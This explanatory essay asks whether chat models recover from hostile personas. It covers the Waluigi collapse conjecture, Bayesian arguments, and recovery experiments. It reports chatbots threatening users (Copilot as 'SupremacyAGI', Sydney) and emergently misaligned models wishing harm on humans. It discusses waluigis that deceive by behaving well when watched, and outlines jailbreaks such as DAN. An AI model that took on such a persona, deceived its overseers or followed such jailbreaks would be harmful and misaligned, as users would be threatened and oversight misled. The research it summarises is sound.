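# Can a language model come back from a bad persona? The Waluigi prediction of one-way collapse and the tests of recovery

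## What a persona is and how one can be undone

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one word or piece of a word at a time. Chatbots built on these models normally write as a polite and helpful assistant, but a prompt or a long conversation can lead the same model to write as a quite different character. A model's persona is the character it is writing as, seen in its behaviour over a stretch of text.

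Suppose a chatbot is helpful for the first four turns of a conversation, where a turn is one message and the reply to it. In the fifth turn, it insults the user and makes threats. From the sixth turn on, the user is friendly and asks ordinary questions. Does the helpful character come back?

Chatbots have turned hostile in this way. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* recounts that in February 2024, users of Microsoft's chatbot Copilot found a question that assumed Copilot was now named SupremacyAGI and had a legal right to their worship. Copilot answered in that role, and when users objected, it threatened them with torture and death. Microsoft ended the episode by patching the exploit within days, so we don't know whether a patient, friendly user could have ended it too.

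### A character inferred from text

Developers first train a model on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could follow, and "mat" gets a high one. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A chatbot produces all its replies this way. The context is all the text the model reads when it predicts the next token, including its own earlier replies.

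A model with only this training is a base model, and it has no default character. It does infer who is writing, because that helps prediction. Understanding AI gave the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, a model released in 2024, 143 words of a later article by one of its own journalists, and the model named the author. For fiction, *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on the blog of the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a story about a woman who asks a former colleague for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To predict a plausible continuation, a model needs some representation of what each character knows and wants.

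Base models don't work well as chatbots because they may not answer the questions they are given. After a question about the capital of France, a base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since questions often come in lists. If the same question appears in a transcript of a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", the likely next line is an answer. Developers build on this in post-training, the further training in which they reinforce helpful and accurate replies in such transcripts and discourage harmful ones. This produces the Assistant, the default helpful persona of a chat model.

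Marks and colleagues argue that after post-training, the network still predicts what a character would say, and that the character is now usually the Assistant. They credit this idea to several earlier writers, including the pseudonymous janus, who described language models as simulators in 2022. On this view, the network is like the laws of physics in a simulated world, and the characters are things that happen in that world. Different text produces different characters, and none of them is the network itself.

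*The Persona Selection Model* gives a formal version of this account. Pre-training (the next-word stage) teaches the model a distribution over personas, including rival hypotheses about the Assistant, which may be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each post-training example raises the weight of the hypotheses that predicted the reply and lowers the weight of the others. The result is a posterior, the probability of each candidate character given the evidence. Because the posterior is still a spread of probabilities, a conversation can shift it again. The hostile fifth turn and everything after it are further evidence about who is speaking.

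Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is. They leave open whether a model has sources of agency outside the Assistant, and they accept that models sometimes drop out of character altogether and produce text more like a base model's. Still, the looseness that the account predicts seems real. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured the internal activity of three open-weight models (models anyone can download) and concluded that post-training steers a model towards the Assistant but only loosely tethers it there. They call this slippage persona drift, and it can happen in ordinary conversations, even when the user isn't trying to manipulate the model.

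### Where a persona is kept

A standard chat model has no memory between replies beyond its context, so when it writes its seventh reply, only the wording of the fifth remains. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that a program sends the full conversation with every request. A newer option, still in testing, lets Anthropic's servers store the conversation so that the program sends only the new messages, but this changes only where the text is kept.

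The same guide mentions that the earlier replies in a conversation need not have come from the model, since a programmer can write them. A researcher can therefore insert a hostile or courteous reply that the model never produced and see what follows.

So if the chatbot is still hostile in turn 7, and nothing else in its set-up calls for hostility, that is because turn 5 is still in its context. Understanding AI describes how one out-of-character reply can enter the context and make a second more likely, and then a third.

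A fault in a personal agent shows how much a persona can depend on text that the user never sees. The agent, Paul, ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and got its character from a system prompt, a block of instructions that the developer places before the conversation. One day it began to refer to Paul as somebody else. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) traced the fault to software that sent the persona text when a session started but left it out when the session resumed, although the conversation history was intact. He then reproduced the fault. After 1 to 15 automated check-ins, 37 of 40 sessions without the persona text went wrong in at least one way, compared with none of the 20 sessions in which the software sent the text every time. Restoring the text at the moment of the test fixed all 10 sessions in which it was tried.

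Conversation history could also maintain the character for a while without the system prompt that had created it. The model remained Paul in all 20 sessions where a rich exchange with a human, instead of an automated check-in, came before the loss of the prompt.

A persona can come from the model's weights, the numbers in the network that training sets, as well as from a prompt. It can then appear in a new conversation without a prompt calling for it, so opening a new chat does not remove it. Marks and colleagues discuss models that, after developers trained them to write insecure code, expressed a desire to harm humans in unrelated conversations, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

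The other place a persona can persist is in stored notes. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that synthesises memories from many past ChatGPT conversations and supplies them to later ones. OpenAI's help page *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* warns that deleting a chat does not delete a memory saved from it, so a user must delete both to remove something fully. These features are meant to carry over facts and preferences, but a note about how the user and a strange character got on would reach the next conversation in the same way, so a new chat would not be a completely fresh start.

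### Four ways of undoing a persona

Someone who wants the Assistant back has four options. They can add contrary evidence, meaning later text that fits a different character better than the one the model is now playing. They can tell the model to stop playing the character. They can remove the text that evoked the persona, by deleting those turns or starting a new conversation. If they control the model, they can also retrain it, which changes the weights.

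In the example of the hostile chatbot, the user's kind message is rather weak evidence against the hostile persona, because people are sometimes friendly to hostile characters. A courteous reply from the chatbot itself should be stronger evidence, but the user cannot supply that directly.

Evidence and instructions are added after turn 5, which stays in the context, whereas removal deletes turn 5. Removal can therefore work where evidence and instructions fail, but its success shows only that the model behaves well when nobody has provoked it. An instruction can also fail because the current character is the one responding to it, and SupremacyAGI responded to objections with threats.

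Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, compared several of these remedies directly, though for false beliefs rather than hostile characters. A simulated user insisted more and more forcefully on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, then stopped, and a repair followed. Shnaidman tested seven open-weight models on two question sets, for 14 combinations, and counted a combination as recovered only if its average behaviour on all five measures came back close to that of a conversation without the pressure.

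| Repair | Is the pressure still in the context? | Combinations recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore the pressure | Yes | 2 of 14 |
| The user retracts the claim | Yes | 2 of 14 |
| Instruction at system level | Yes | 2 of 14 |
| Request that the model check its own answer | Yes | 3 of 14 |
| Neutral summary in place of the history | In part | 11 of 14 |
| Reconstruction of the facts of the task | In part | 12 of 14 |
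| Deletion of the pressure, or a fresh context | No | 14 of 14 |

These models seemed fully recoverable when text was deleted from the history, but most seemed stuck when they were only given instructions. When Shnaidman kept the whole history and added trusted evidence about the right answer, accuracy rose to 0.929, from 0.368 with a plain instruction to ignore the pressure. The share of questions on which the models still preferred the user's wrong answer fell from 41.2% to 4.3%. This is close to a best case, because the evidence came from the benchmark's own reference answers, but it shows that old text can stay in place and lose most of its influence.

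How far this applies to personas is uncertain. The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters. The histories also mixed the user's insistence with the model's own replies, so the experiment cannot separate deference to the user from consistency with what the model had already written. That difference matters a lot for a hostile persona, because the model itself wrote the hostile words.

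Retraining differs from the other three because it changes the model rather than the text it reads. It is the obvious remedy for a persona in the weights, where there is no text to remove. But a retrained model that behaves well in fresh conversations may still take up the old character when prompted to. The history of jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse) gives some reason for caution. In the best-known early one, from December 2022, users told ChatGPT to pretend to be DAN, a character free of all rules. According to Understanding AI, users kept finding new jailbreaks as OpenAI patched old ones, and DAN went through at least 13 versions in the following year.

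Recovery here means a return to the behaviour the model would have shown without the push, and a test can miss behaviour that has not returned. In Fraile Navarro's replications, the user told the lapsed agent, as in the original incident, that its messages were coming through on the chat service Discord. Normal conversation resumed in 13 of 37 affected sessions. He then ran a larger batch in which he asked agents that seemed from their manner to have recovered who the user was talking to. Only 1 of 18 answered as Paul, while all 17 agents that had kept their persona text did. The scoring rule he had fixed in advance gave 0 of 18 and 15 of 17.

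### Attractors, absorbing states and hysteresis

Three terms from the study of changing systems run through the debate about personas, and writers sometimes use one where they mean another.

An attractor is a state that a process tends to move towards from many starting points and returns to after small pushes. A marble in a bowl rolls to the bottom wherever you let it go. It rolls back if you nudge it, but a hard enough flick will send it over the rim.

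An absorbing state is one that a process can enter but never leave, like the last square in snakes and ladders.

Hysteresis means that a system's present behaviour depends on what happened to it before, so removing the influence that changed it does not restore its original behaviour. For example, a steel needle stroked with a magnet stays magnetic after you put the magnet away, and it takes heat or an opposing magnetic field to demagnetise it.

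A chatbot's behaviour unavoidably depends to some degree on the path of the conversation, because that path is its context. Shnaidman measured how much of a push's effect remains afterwards with a "hysteresis gap", the probability of the user's wrong answer after the repair minus its probability in a clean context. This is one form of residue, the difference from clean-context behaviour that remains after someone has withdrawn a push. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on questions about common misconceptions, the wrong answer had a mean probability of 0.166 in a clean context, 0.897 under strong pressure and 0.665 after an instruction to ignore that pressure. The residue was 0.665 − 0.166 = 0.499, so most of the effect remained. For the larger Qwen2.5-7B, on the same questions, the probability rose from 0.096 to 0.926 and fell back to 0.107, a residue of 0.011.

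In five combinations with a large residue, Shnaidman also deleted the pressure in stages. The mean residue was 0.462 with the full history, 0.408 without the most forceful turn, and 0.001 without any of the pressure, so the whole effect came from the text of the conversation.

The word "attractor" causes the most confusion because people on both sides use it. Lu and colleagues describe an Assistant attractor, after a case in which ordinary how-to questions drew a jailbroken model back towards its default persona. In a widely read 2023 post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Cleo Nardo conjectured the reverse, that the attractors are waluigis, hidden opposites of the well-behaved character (the luigi) that can pretend to be it. Nardo also argued that a single line revealing the waluigi makes the luigi "permanently vanish". That would make the waluigi an absorbing state, one the model never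 leaves, which is a much stronger claim than calling it an attractor.

If Nardo's argument is right, the chatbot that turned hostile in turn 5 will not return to the Assistant persona however the conversation continues, because a hostile character can also be polite, so no amount of politeness rules it out. If the persona is instead an ordinary inference from the text so far, the Assistant should return once enough later text fits it better than the hostile character.

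## The Waluigi argument for one-way collapse

Cleo Nardo's post made the Waluigi idea famous, but the name is slightly older. Know Your Meme's *Waluigi Effect (Artificial Intelligence)* traces it to 20 February 2023, when people on Twitter were trying to explain why Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, was behaving so badly. A user called @kartographien suggested that training a chatbot to have certain properties also creates a "shadow" assistant with the opposite ones. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's Mario games. Janus, who had described language models as simulators, had made a similar point about the DAN jailbreak on 8 February and called the effect enantiodromia, Carl Jung's term for the way an extreme tendency brings out its opposite.

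Sources disagree about who coined the name. Some people credit janus, who used it on Twitter the same day as @kartographien, but a wiki page about the writer, *Janus*, says both the name and Nardo's post are wrongly attributed to janus. @kartographien's definition is almost word for word the one Nardo published less than two weeks later. That suggests a close connection, but neither page says they are the same person, so the question is unresolved. Know Your Meme dates Nardo's post to 2 March, while LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect*, a page on the forum where the post appeared, gives 3:22 UTC on 3 March, which was still the evening of 2 March in the United States.

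### Two claims under one name

Nardo makes two claims that people often conflate. The elicitation claim is that training a model to have some property makes it easier to get the exact opposite from it. The collapse claim is that a chatbot that mixes good and bad characters will eventually turn into the bad one during a conversation and stay that way. Nardo defines the Waluigi effect by the elicitation claim and calls the collapse claim a "tentative conjecture".

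Either claim could be true without the other. A model might be easy to turn hostile and just as easy to turn back, or it might rarely turn hostile but never recover when it does. Whether a model can come back from a bad persona depends on whether the collapse claim is true.

Later writers mostly use "Waluigi effect" to mean something closer to the elicitation claim. In May, Fortune (2023) explained it as AI systems going rogue and producing the opposite of what users wanted. LessWrong defines it as the ease with which a prompt can switch a model to an opposite personality, and its examples include a liberal who turns conservative and a hero who turns out to be a villain. Neither description requires the change to be permanent.

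### Why the opposite might be close at hand

The main example in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* is a chatbot called Bob. The developer writes a short dialogue in which Alice tells Bob that he hates croissants and would never eat one. Bob agrees that they are terrible and says he is loyal to the full English breakfast. The user's question follows, and the model has to write Bob's answer. The developer wants the luigi, a Bob who really hates croissants. But the dialogue also fits the waluigi, a Bob who secretly loves them.

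Nardo gives three reasons to expect the waluigi, and regards them as one explanation expressed in different ways.

One is that rules tend to appear in text where somebody breaks them. A reader who found Bob's dialogue on the first page of a novel might guess that he lives under a tyranny that controls what people eat for breakfast, and that he will join the rebels by the end. Outside fiction, too, if a forum has a rule against discussing pink elephants, somebody there has probably been discussing them. A model trained on such text would learn to expect violations near rules, including rules it has never seen before.

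Nardo also argues that once you have described a character, describing its opposite takes little extra information. A character can be treated as a list of traits, each with a number for its direction and strength, so that ChatGPT might score +0.8 for polite and −0.7 for racist. Most of the information goes into specifying the traits. If, to use invented numbers, it takes 1,000 bits to pick out a character with ten traits, reversing all ten takes only 10 more bits, one for each sign, while describing the reversed character from scratch would take about 1,000 again. Training that has found the luigi has therefore supplied nearly all the information needed to find the waluigi.

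The formal version of this argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something, though Nardo suspects that the probability the model assigns to the character is what really matters. A commenter objected that the saving is often small by such a measure. The model's training data already covers Captain Picard from *Star Trek*, so his name describes him in only a couple of tokens, and adding "evil" is then a sizeable part of the description.

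The remaining reason is that stories pair protagonists with antagonists. A reader of *101 Dalmatians* who knows that Roger and Anita are kind and love dogs can guess that the villain will be someone like Cruella De Vil. But Roger and Anita never turn into Cruella. She is a separate character, so this pattern is much better evidence that a villain will appear somewhere in the text than that the Assistant itself will change.

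These reasons show at most that training makes the opposite character easier to describe, not that it makes that character more likely to appear. The commenter who objected to the complexity argument also thought that Nardo had the framing backwards, and that OpenAI's training had made mean behaviour harder to get out of ChatGPT while people paid more attention to the rare successes. This seems at least as plausible as Nardo's account, and choosing between them requires experiments on trained models.

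### A formal model of the elicitation claim

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a paper first posted in September 2025, put the elicitation claim into mathematical form. They treat a model as a pool of components, each with its own probabilities for what comes next:

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ

Here o is an outcome, such as the next token, and Pᵢ(o) is the probability that component i gives it. The weights β are non-negative and sum to one, and Z rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Because the components are multiplied rather than averaged, a single component that gives an outcome a tiny probability can make its pooled probability much smaller. The weights are exponents, so they are not the probabilities that particular characters are speaking.

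Suppose someone raises Luigi's weight while keeping the model's overall output nearly the same. Raising Luigi's weight alone would shift the output, so other weights must change to cancel most of the shift. Lee and colleagues prove that components aligned with Luigi must lose weight, anti-aligned components must gain it, or both. If the aligned components don't lose enough, an anti-aligned component must gain weight, and Lee and colleagues call that component Waluigi.

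Suppose Luigi shifts the output by +1 per unit of weight, Waluigi by −1, and a neutral component by 0. If Luigi's weight rises by 0.1, Waluigi's also rises by 0.1, and the neutral component's falls by 0.2, the total shift is 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0, as required. But if the pool contains a second helpful component, also at +1, its weight can fall by 0.1 instead, and Waluigi's need not rise.

The paper includes a simpler version with a single Waluigi, in which no aligned or neutral component loses weight. Its conditions can't be met when the output barely changes. The weights must sum to one, so if Luigi gains weight and only Waluigi can lose it, Waluigi's weight must shrink. The general result still holds, but it doesn't rule out escape through a second helpful component.

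The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the output barely changes. Lee and colleagues motivate this assumption by the penalties that developers often use to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original. But post-training usually aims to change behaviour a good deal, and if the output can change as much as strengthening Luigi would change it, the theorem doesn't require Waluigi to grow. Even when the assumption holds, a heavier Waluigi doesn't mean more bad behaviour until somebody prompts for it, because the output hardly changes.

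A further theorem shows that, for the same small amount of change to the model, bringing Waluigi out and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than reinforcing Luigi alone does, at least to a first approximation. This remedy involves a trainer changing the model from outside. Both theorems cover a single moment of prediction rather than a conversation over several replies, so they bear on the elicitation claim but not on the collapse claim. Lee and colleagues also caution that "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for directions in their mathematics, which may not match any persona that researchers could find inside a real network.

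### How one bad line could settle the matter

The argument for collapse in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* assumes that a chatbot's next line comes from a mixture of all the characters that fit the text so far. For Bob, it goes like this:

1. The text fits both a luigi who hates croissants and a waluigi who is pretending to, so the model gives each some probability.
2. The waluigi might at any point do something that the luigi never would, such as announce his love of croissants. Since he is part of the mixture, there is some chance that the model will write this.
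3. If it does, the announcement enters the context and rules out the luigi.
4. Nothing Bob could write would rule out the waluigi in the same way, because a waluigi can pretend to be a luigi and write whatever a luigi would.
5. The mixture can therefore collapse to the waluigi in one line but can never collapse to the luigi, and a long enough conversation will end with the waluigi.

Several readers disputed the last step, arguing that a collapse that could happen at any moment might still never happen. Nardo conceded in the comments that "attractor" was perhaps the wrong word. Nardo meant that the luigi's probability grows slowly and can fall again, while the waluigi's can jump to 100% in a single token and stay there. Nardo's other evidence was a set of Sydney transcripts in which the chatbot turned rude and supposedly never became polite again.

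The argument depends on waluigis surviving post-training. Nardo thinks they do, because a character who behaves well whenever someone is watching earns the same rewards as a sincere one. Commenters replied that equal rewards would not make the pretender any stronger, and that any waluigi that revealed itself during training would be penalised. The surviving waluigis would then be the ones least likely to reveal themselves without a special trigger. Nardo seemed to accept something like this, and suggested that each remaining waluigi has its own triggering phrase.

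Nardo remarks that the difference between good and bad lines is connected to the asymmetry of Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the average evidence each observation gives against a false hypothesis when another is true. For a true distribution P and a false one Q, it is the average of log(P/Q) over samples from P. It is asymmetric because swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

Suppose a luigi is always polite and a waluigi is polite in nine replies out of ten. When the luigi is speaking, every reply is polite and favours the luigi by only 1 to 0.9, or about 0.15 bits. The waluigi will eventually write a rude reply, which the luigi never would, so the divergence of the waluigi from the luigi is infinite.

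The infinity comes entirely from the assumption that a luigi is never rude. If the luigi is rude once in 1,000 replies, the average evidence per reply is about 0.14 bits when the luigi is speaking and 0.53 bits when the waluigi is. The second figure is still larger, but by a factor of less than four. One rude reply now favours the waluigi by 100 to 1, and about 45 polite replies would cancel it if the waluigi is polite nine times in ten.

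A small allowance of this kind seems right for real chatbots. A helpful assistant may write something rude because it misread a joke or because the user asked for a villain's speech. Language models also give every token a nonzero probability, so no line is impossible for any character. Step 3 can show at most that a bad line makes the luigi very unlikely.

Another difficulty is that if a waluigi pretends to be polite nine times in ten, a chatbot that has collapsed into one should too, and the user would see good behaviour come back. Nardo's reading of the Sydney transcripts therefore requires the waluigi to stop pretending once it has been exposed. But then a polite reply would be strong evidence for the luigi, since an exposed waluigi wouldn't write one. The model might still stay stuck, because while it writes as the waluigi it produces no polite replies to provide that evidence. If a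 programmer inserted one into the conversation, though, it should make the model much more likely to return to the luigi.

One reader tried Nardo's jailbreak, in which rebels free a prisoner called Chad McCool from OpenAI's rules. The reader reported getting one harmful answer, after which ChatGPT responded to further requests as a well-behaved assistant again. Nardo asked why this should be a luigi and not a deceptive waluigi. The reader was about 90% confident that it wasn't deceptive, partly because plain helpfulness is the simpler explanation and partly because helpfulness accounts for nearly everything else ChatGPT writes.

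Nardo's question is reasonable if we are worried about what the character might do later. But if good behaviour counts as a waluigi pretending, no conversation could be evidence against the collapse claim. The claim is testable only if it is about behaviour, and in this informal test good behaviour returned.

### Characters who only pretend to be bad

In a comment on *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Zachary Witten objected to step 3 by pointing out that good characters also pretend to be bad, such as Captain Renault, the cynical police chief in *Casablanca* who ends up on the hero's side. If such characters are common in fiction, a luigi might write a hostile line after all.

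Witten also suggested how a user might persuade Sydney to drop its hostility. The user would congratulate it on tricking its creator into thinking it was hostile, then say that nobody was watching any more and that the two of them could talk as friends again. The old insults would stay in the context, but they would now have an innocent explanation. This should be stronger evidence against a hostile character than ordinary friendliness, which leaves the insults unexplained.

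Nardo agreed that some luigis would survive the bad line, since some would only have been pretending to go rogue. This gives up the claim that the luigi vanishes completely. Nardo countered that these double agents are probably rare and aren't what anyone wanted. A double agent is deceptive and manipulative, so Nardo called it a "wawaluigi". It would also keep answering forbidden questions, because refusing would reveal that it was pretending.

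The point about forbidden questions works well for jailbreaks, where a character may have to misbehave to be convincing. It is weaker for Witten's Sydney example, where the user has told the chatbot that the act is over. A double agent who believed this would have no reason to stay rude, so its behaviour would recover even if its character remained suspect. Nardo estimated that such characters are rare but called this a guess.

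### How often villains reform

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what usually happens in stories. One commenter thought that a character who seems good is more likely to turn out bad than a villain is to turn good. Others pointed to the "heel–face turn", a fans' term for a villain who changes sides, and to brainwashed heroes who come to their senses, both common in superhero comics. When a sceptic asked for three stories that begin with an evil lead and end with a good one, someone listed six, including *Despicable Me* and *Megamind*. The list shows that reform is a familiar plot, but not how common it is compared with betrayal, and nobody in the discussion had counted.

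A commenter noted that a chatbot that started out helpful would have to go from good to bad and back to good, which is a less common plot than a simple change from bad to good. If this is right, a persona that was hostile from the first line should be easier to reform than one that began as the Assistant and then turned hostile, provided the turn is still in the context. Another reader thought that deceivers in fiction rarely become honest without a long character arc, which predicts slow recovery, a much weaker claim than one-way collapse.

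If the model gets stuck because stories seldom contain more than one reversal, a villain who reforms should be stuck as well. One commenter proposed starting with Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, and letting the three ghosts make him permanently generous. Nardo rejected similar schemes on the grounds that a character introduced as pretending to be harmful will probably do harmful things. That objection doesn't apply to Scrooge, who really is a miser before he changes. Good characters should be traps too if the trap comes from the shape of stories, but not if it comes from pretending.

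It isn't clear that a chatbot should follow the plots of novels. One commenter argued that a language model predicts authors, and that authors write inconsistent characters or reveal that the last chapter was a dream, so the model should never be very sure that a character can't change. Another expected that the collapse either wasn't real or would mostly disappear as models trained on more conversations with AI assistants. When Nardo wrote, ChatGPT was three months old and there were few such conversations to train on. A model trained on many transcripts in which an assistant made a small lapse and then corrected itself should predict the same of the Assistant, even if villains rarely reform in fiction.

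## What Bayesian updating predicts about the way back

If bad lines count against the luigi and good lines count for it, we can use Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities when evidence arrives, to calculate how many good lines make up for a bad one.

Suppose that only a luigi or a waluigi could be writing a chatbot's lines. The prior odds are the odds between them before any line appears. Each new line multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the luigi would write that line at that point, divided by the probability that the waluigi would. This gives the posterior odds. On a logarithmic scale, multiplying becomes adding:

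log posterior odds = log prior odds + sum of the log likelihood ratios

Suppose the prior odds favour the luigi by 1,000 to 1, and a rude line is 50 times as likely to come from the waluigi. One rude line cuts the odds to 20 to 1, and a second makes them 2.5 to 1 in favour of the waluigi. Polite lines shift the odds back towards the luigi. A character that has become less likely can become more likely again, unless the text contains a line that character would never write.

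Xie and colleagues argued in 2021 that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, is an implicit form of Bayesian inference. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) summarises the explanation, which is that the ability emerges because pre-training teaches models to keep long texts coherent.

*The Persona Selection Model* applies Bayesian updating to characters. One early way to get a base model to act as an assistant was to start the prompt with fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant behaved helpfully. Marks and colleagues describe this as conditioning in the sense of probability theory, because the samples make a helpful reply the most probable continuation. They explain some jailbreaks the same way. Certain near-gibberish strings cause a model to open its reply with something like "Sure,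 here's", and compliance is then the most likely continuation.

### Why collapse isn't inevitable

Nardo argued that because a waluigi could reveal itself at any line, it will do so if the conversation is long enough. Leo Gao objected in the comments that each line of good behaviour makes the luigi a little more likely. The chance of a revelation at the next line therefore falls, and it can fall fast enough that none ever comes.

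In Vivek Hebbar's example, the luigi always writes A, the waluigi writes A or B with equal chance, and the two start out equally likely. Each A doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. The chance that the first B comes at line 1 is 25%, at line 2 12.5%, and at line 3 6.25%. The total chance of ever seeing a B approaches 50% as the conversation gets longer, but never exceeds it.

That 50% is the chance that the waluigi was the author from the start. Another commenter made the point with a similar example. A model that updates after every line and draws the next line from the updated mixture produces each text as often as a model that picks one character at the start and has it write every line.

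By the martingale property, the expected value of a probability after an update equals its value before the update. This holds for a Bayesian model that reads the whole conversation and writes all of it from its own predictions. In Hebbar's example, the waluigi's probability starts at 50%. The model has a 75% chance of writing A, which lowers that probability to 33.3%, and a 25% chance of writing B, which raises it to 100%. The average is still 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5.

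Nardo was right that the luigi gains probability slowly while the waluigi can jump to certainty in one step, but the jumps are rare enough to balance the slow gains exactly. A waluigi that starts at 1% probability has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching certainty.

A Bayesian model can come back from a bad persona, but the martingale property means we shouldn't expect it to do so on its own. If a rude line has raised the waluigi's probability to 98%, the expected probability stays at 98% for as long as the model writes alone.

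### What a limited memory changes

Tom Shlomi and Abram Demski tried to defend Nardo's conclusion by pointing out that a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. Once old lines drop out of the context, they no longer affect the model's predictions, so the evidence favoring the luigi over the waluigi stops accumulating.

Suppose a model reading the lines of Hebbar's characters sees only the last ten and applies the same even prior odds each time. Ten As in a row favour the luigi by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1, so the waluigi's probability never falls below 1/1,025. The chance of a B at each line is at least half of that, or 1 in 2,050, so a B is certain to come eventually. The average wait from a window of ten As is 2,050 lines.

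This effect weakens very quickly as the window grows. The average wait is about 2.1 million lines with a 20-line window and about 2.5 × 10³⁰ lines with a 100-line window. The effect is much stronger if the waluigi imitates the luigi more closely. If the waluigi writes B only once in 100 lines, even 100 As in a row favour the luigi by less than 3 to 1, and the average wait with a 100-line window is only about 370 lines.

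But a model with a limited memory also loses bad lines from that memory. After a B, the model with a ten-line window writes as the waluigi until ten As in a row push the last B out of the window. This takes 2,046 lines on average, and the odds then favor the luigi by 1,024 to 1 again. Over a very long text, the model writes about half the lines as each character. The limited memory makes the collapse inevitable but also temporary, so it can't support the claim that the luigi vanishes for good.

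Nardo replied that the transitions "aren't inevitable" and that waluigis are only "approximately-absorbing". Other states are also approximately absorbing, such as a model repeating the same word endlessly. One commenter recalled waluigis appearing sooner than the size of GPT-3's context could explain, and another suspected that people had cherry-picked those examples.

### How many polite lines undo a rude one

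Suppose now that the luigi is rude in 1% of its lines. The number of polite lines needed to bring the odds back to where they were before one rude line then depends on how well the waluigi pretends:

| How often the waluigi is rude | One rude line favours the waluigi by | One polite line favours the luigi by | Polite lines needed to undo one rude line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 9.9 | about 2 |
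| 50% | 50 | 1.98 | about 6 |
| 5% | 5 | 1.04 | about 39 |
| 2% | 2 | 1.01 | about 68 |

In the second row, for instance, the luigi produces a polite line with probability 0.99 and the waluigi with probability 0.5, a ratio of 1.98. Six polite lines therefore shift the odds toward the luigi by a factor of 1.98^6, or about 60, which is enough to cancel the factor of 50.

When the waluigi pretends well, the return is therefore slow, because polite lines hardly distinguish it from the luigi. But however well it pretends, undoing a rude line in this example never takes more than 99 polite ones, because the luigi itself produces 99 polite lines for every rude one.

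Making the luigi more polite adds only a few lines to the recovery. If it is rude once in a million lines and the waluigi is rude half the time, one rude line favours the waluigi by 500,000 to 1, but about 19 polite lines cancel that evidence. The return is impossible only if the luigi's probability of being rude is exactly zero, because a single rude line then rules the luigi out.

Even that assumes characters never change. Suppose the luigi is never rude, the waluigi is rude half the time, and a waluigi has a 1% chance of reforming before each line. A rude line still proves the waluigi wrote it, but after six polite lines in a row, the character is more likely than not to have reformed. Recovery is slow if the model assigns reform a low probability, and impossible only if that probability is zero.

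Slow returns also matter less to the user than they appear to in the table. Starting from even odds, one rude line raises the probability of a waluigi that is rude half the time to 98%, and the chance that the next line is rude too is 49%. For a waluigi that is rude 5% of the time, the same line raises the probability to 83%, but the chance of more rudeness is only 4.3%. The characters that are hardest to dislodge behave well nearly all the time. The exception is a character that behaves badly only after a particular trigger, because its lines before the trigger would look the same as a luigi's.

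### Who supplies the contrary evidence

The more lines a hostile model writes, the harder it usually becomes for it to return to the polite persona. If the waluigi is rude half the time, it writes on average one rude line for every polite one. The rude line multiplies the odds in the waluigi's favour by 50 and the polite line divides them by 1.98, so each pair raises the odds by a factor of about 25.

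The user's friendly messages may not make up for this. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that people are 1.5 times as likely to send a friendly message to a luigi as to a waluigi. Ten such messages in a row would more than cancel one rude line. In a normal chat, though, the chatbot replies after each message, and its replies favour the waluigi by a factor of about five on average, so each exchange still tends to shift the odds towards the waluigi.

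An ordinary user might therefore conclude that the chatbot is trapped in the bad persona when it is only updating on its own words. Friendliness is not strong enough evidence to bring it back. That takes something like Witten's innocent explanation for the insults, or polite replies that a programmer inserts into the conversation.

### A formula for how examples install a persona

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tested whether this kind of rule predicts when a real model takes on a persona. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model. They asked it whether it would make statements such as that it would do whatever it takes to get what it wants. Before each question, they placed up to 128 similar exchanges in which the assistant answered as a persona would. The personas were psychopathic,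 Machiavellian, narcissistic, morally nihilistic, or convinced that life has no meaning. They then measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to the new question.

They also used activation steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, in order to strengthen or weaken a trait. They combined the two influences in one formula:

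log odds of the persona = a × m + b + γ × N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples in the context and m is the strength of the steering. The researchers fitted the other four values to the model's behaviour. b is the log prior odds, while a and γ measure how much effect steering and examples have, respectively. If α, the discount in the exponent, were zero, every example would count equally, as in the basic rule. If it were 0.5, 16 examples would carry only four times as much evidence as one.

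Across the five personas, the formula's predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take for the persona to become more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for two other small models, although the second correlation was 0.91 for one of them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, began to match the persona after only a few examples, and the formula fitted it equally well.

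This is good evidence that examples push a persona's log odds up smoothly and that its behaviour changes quickly near even odds. It is weaker evidence that models are Bayesian in general, because the held-out data differed from the rest only in steering strength, and the formula describes average behaviour, not individual conversations.

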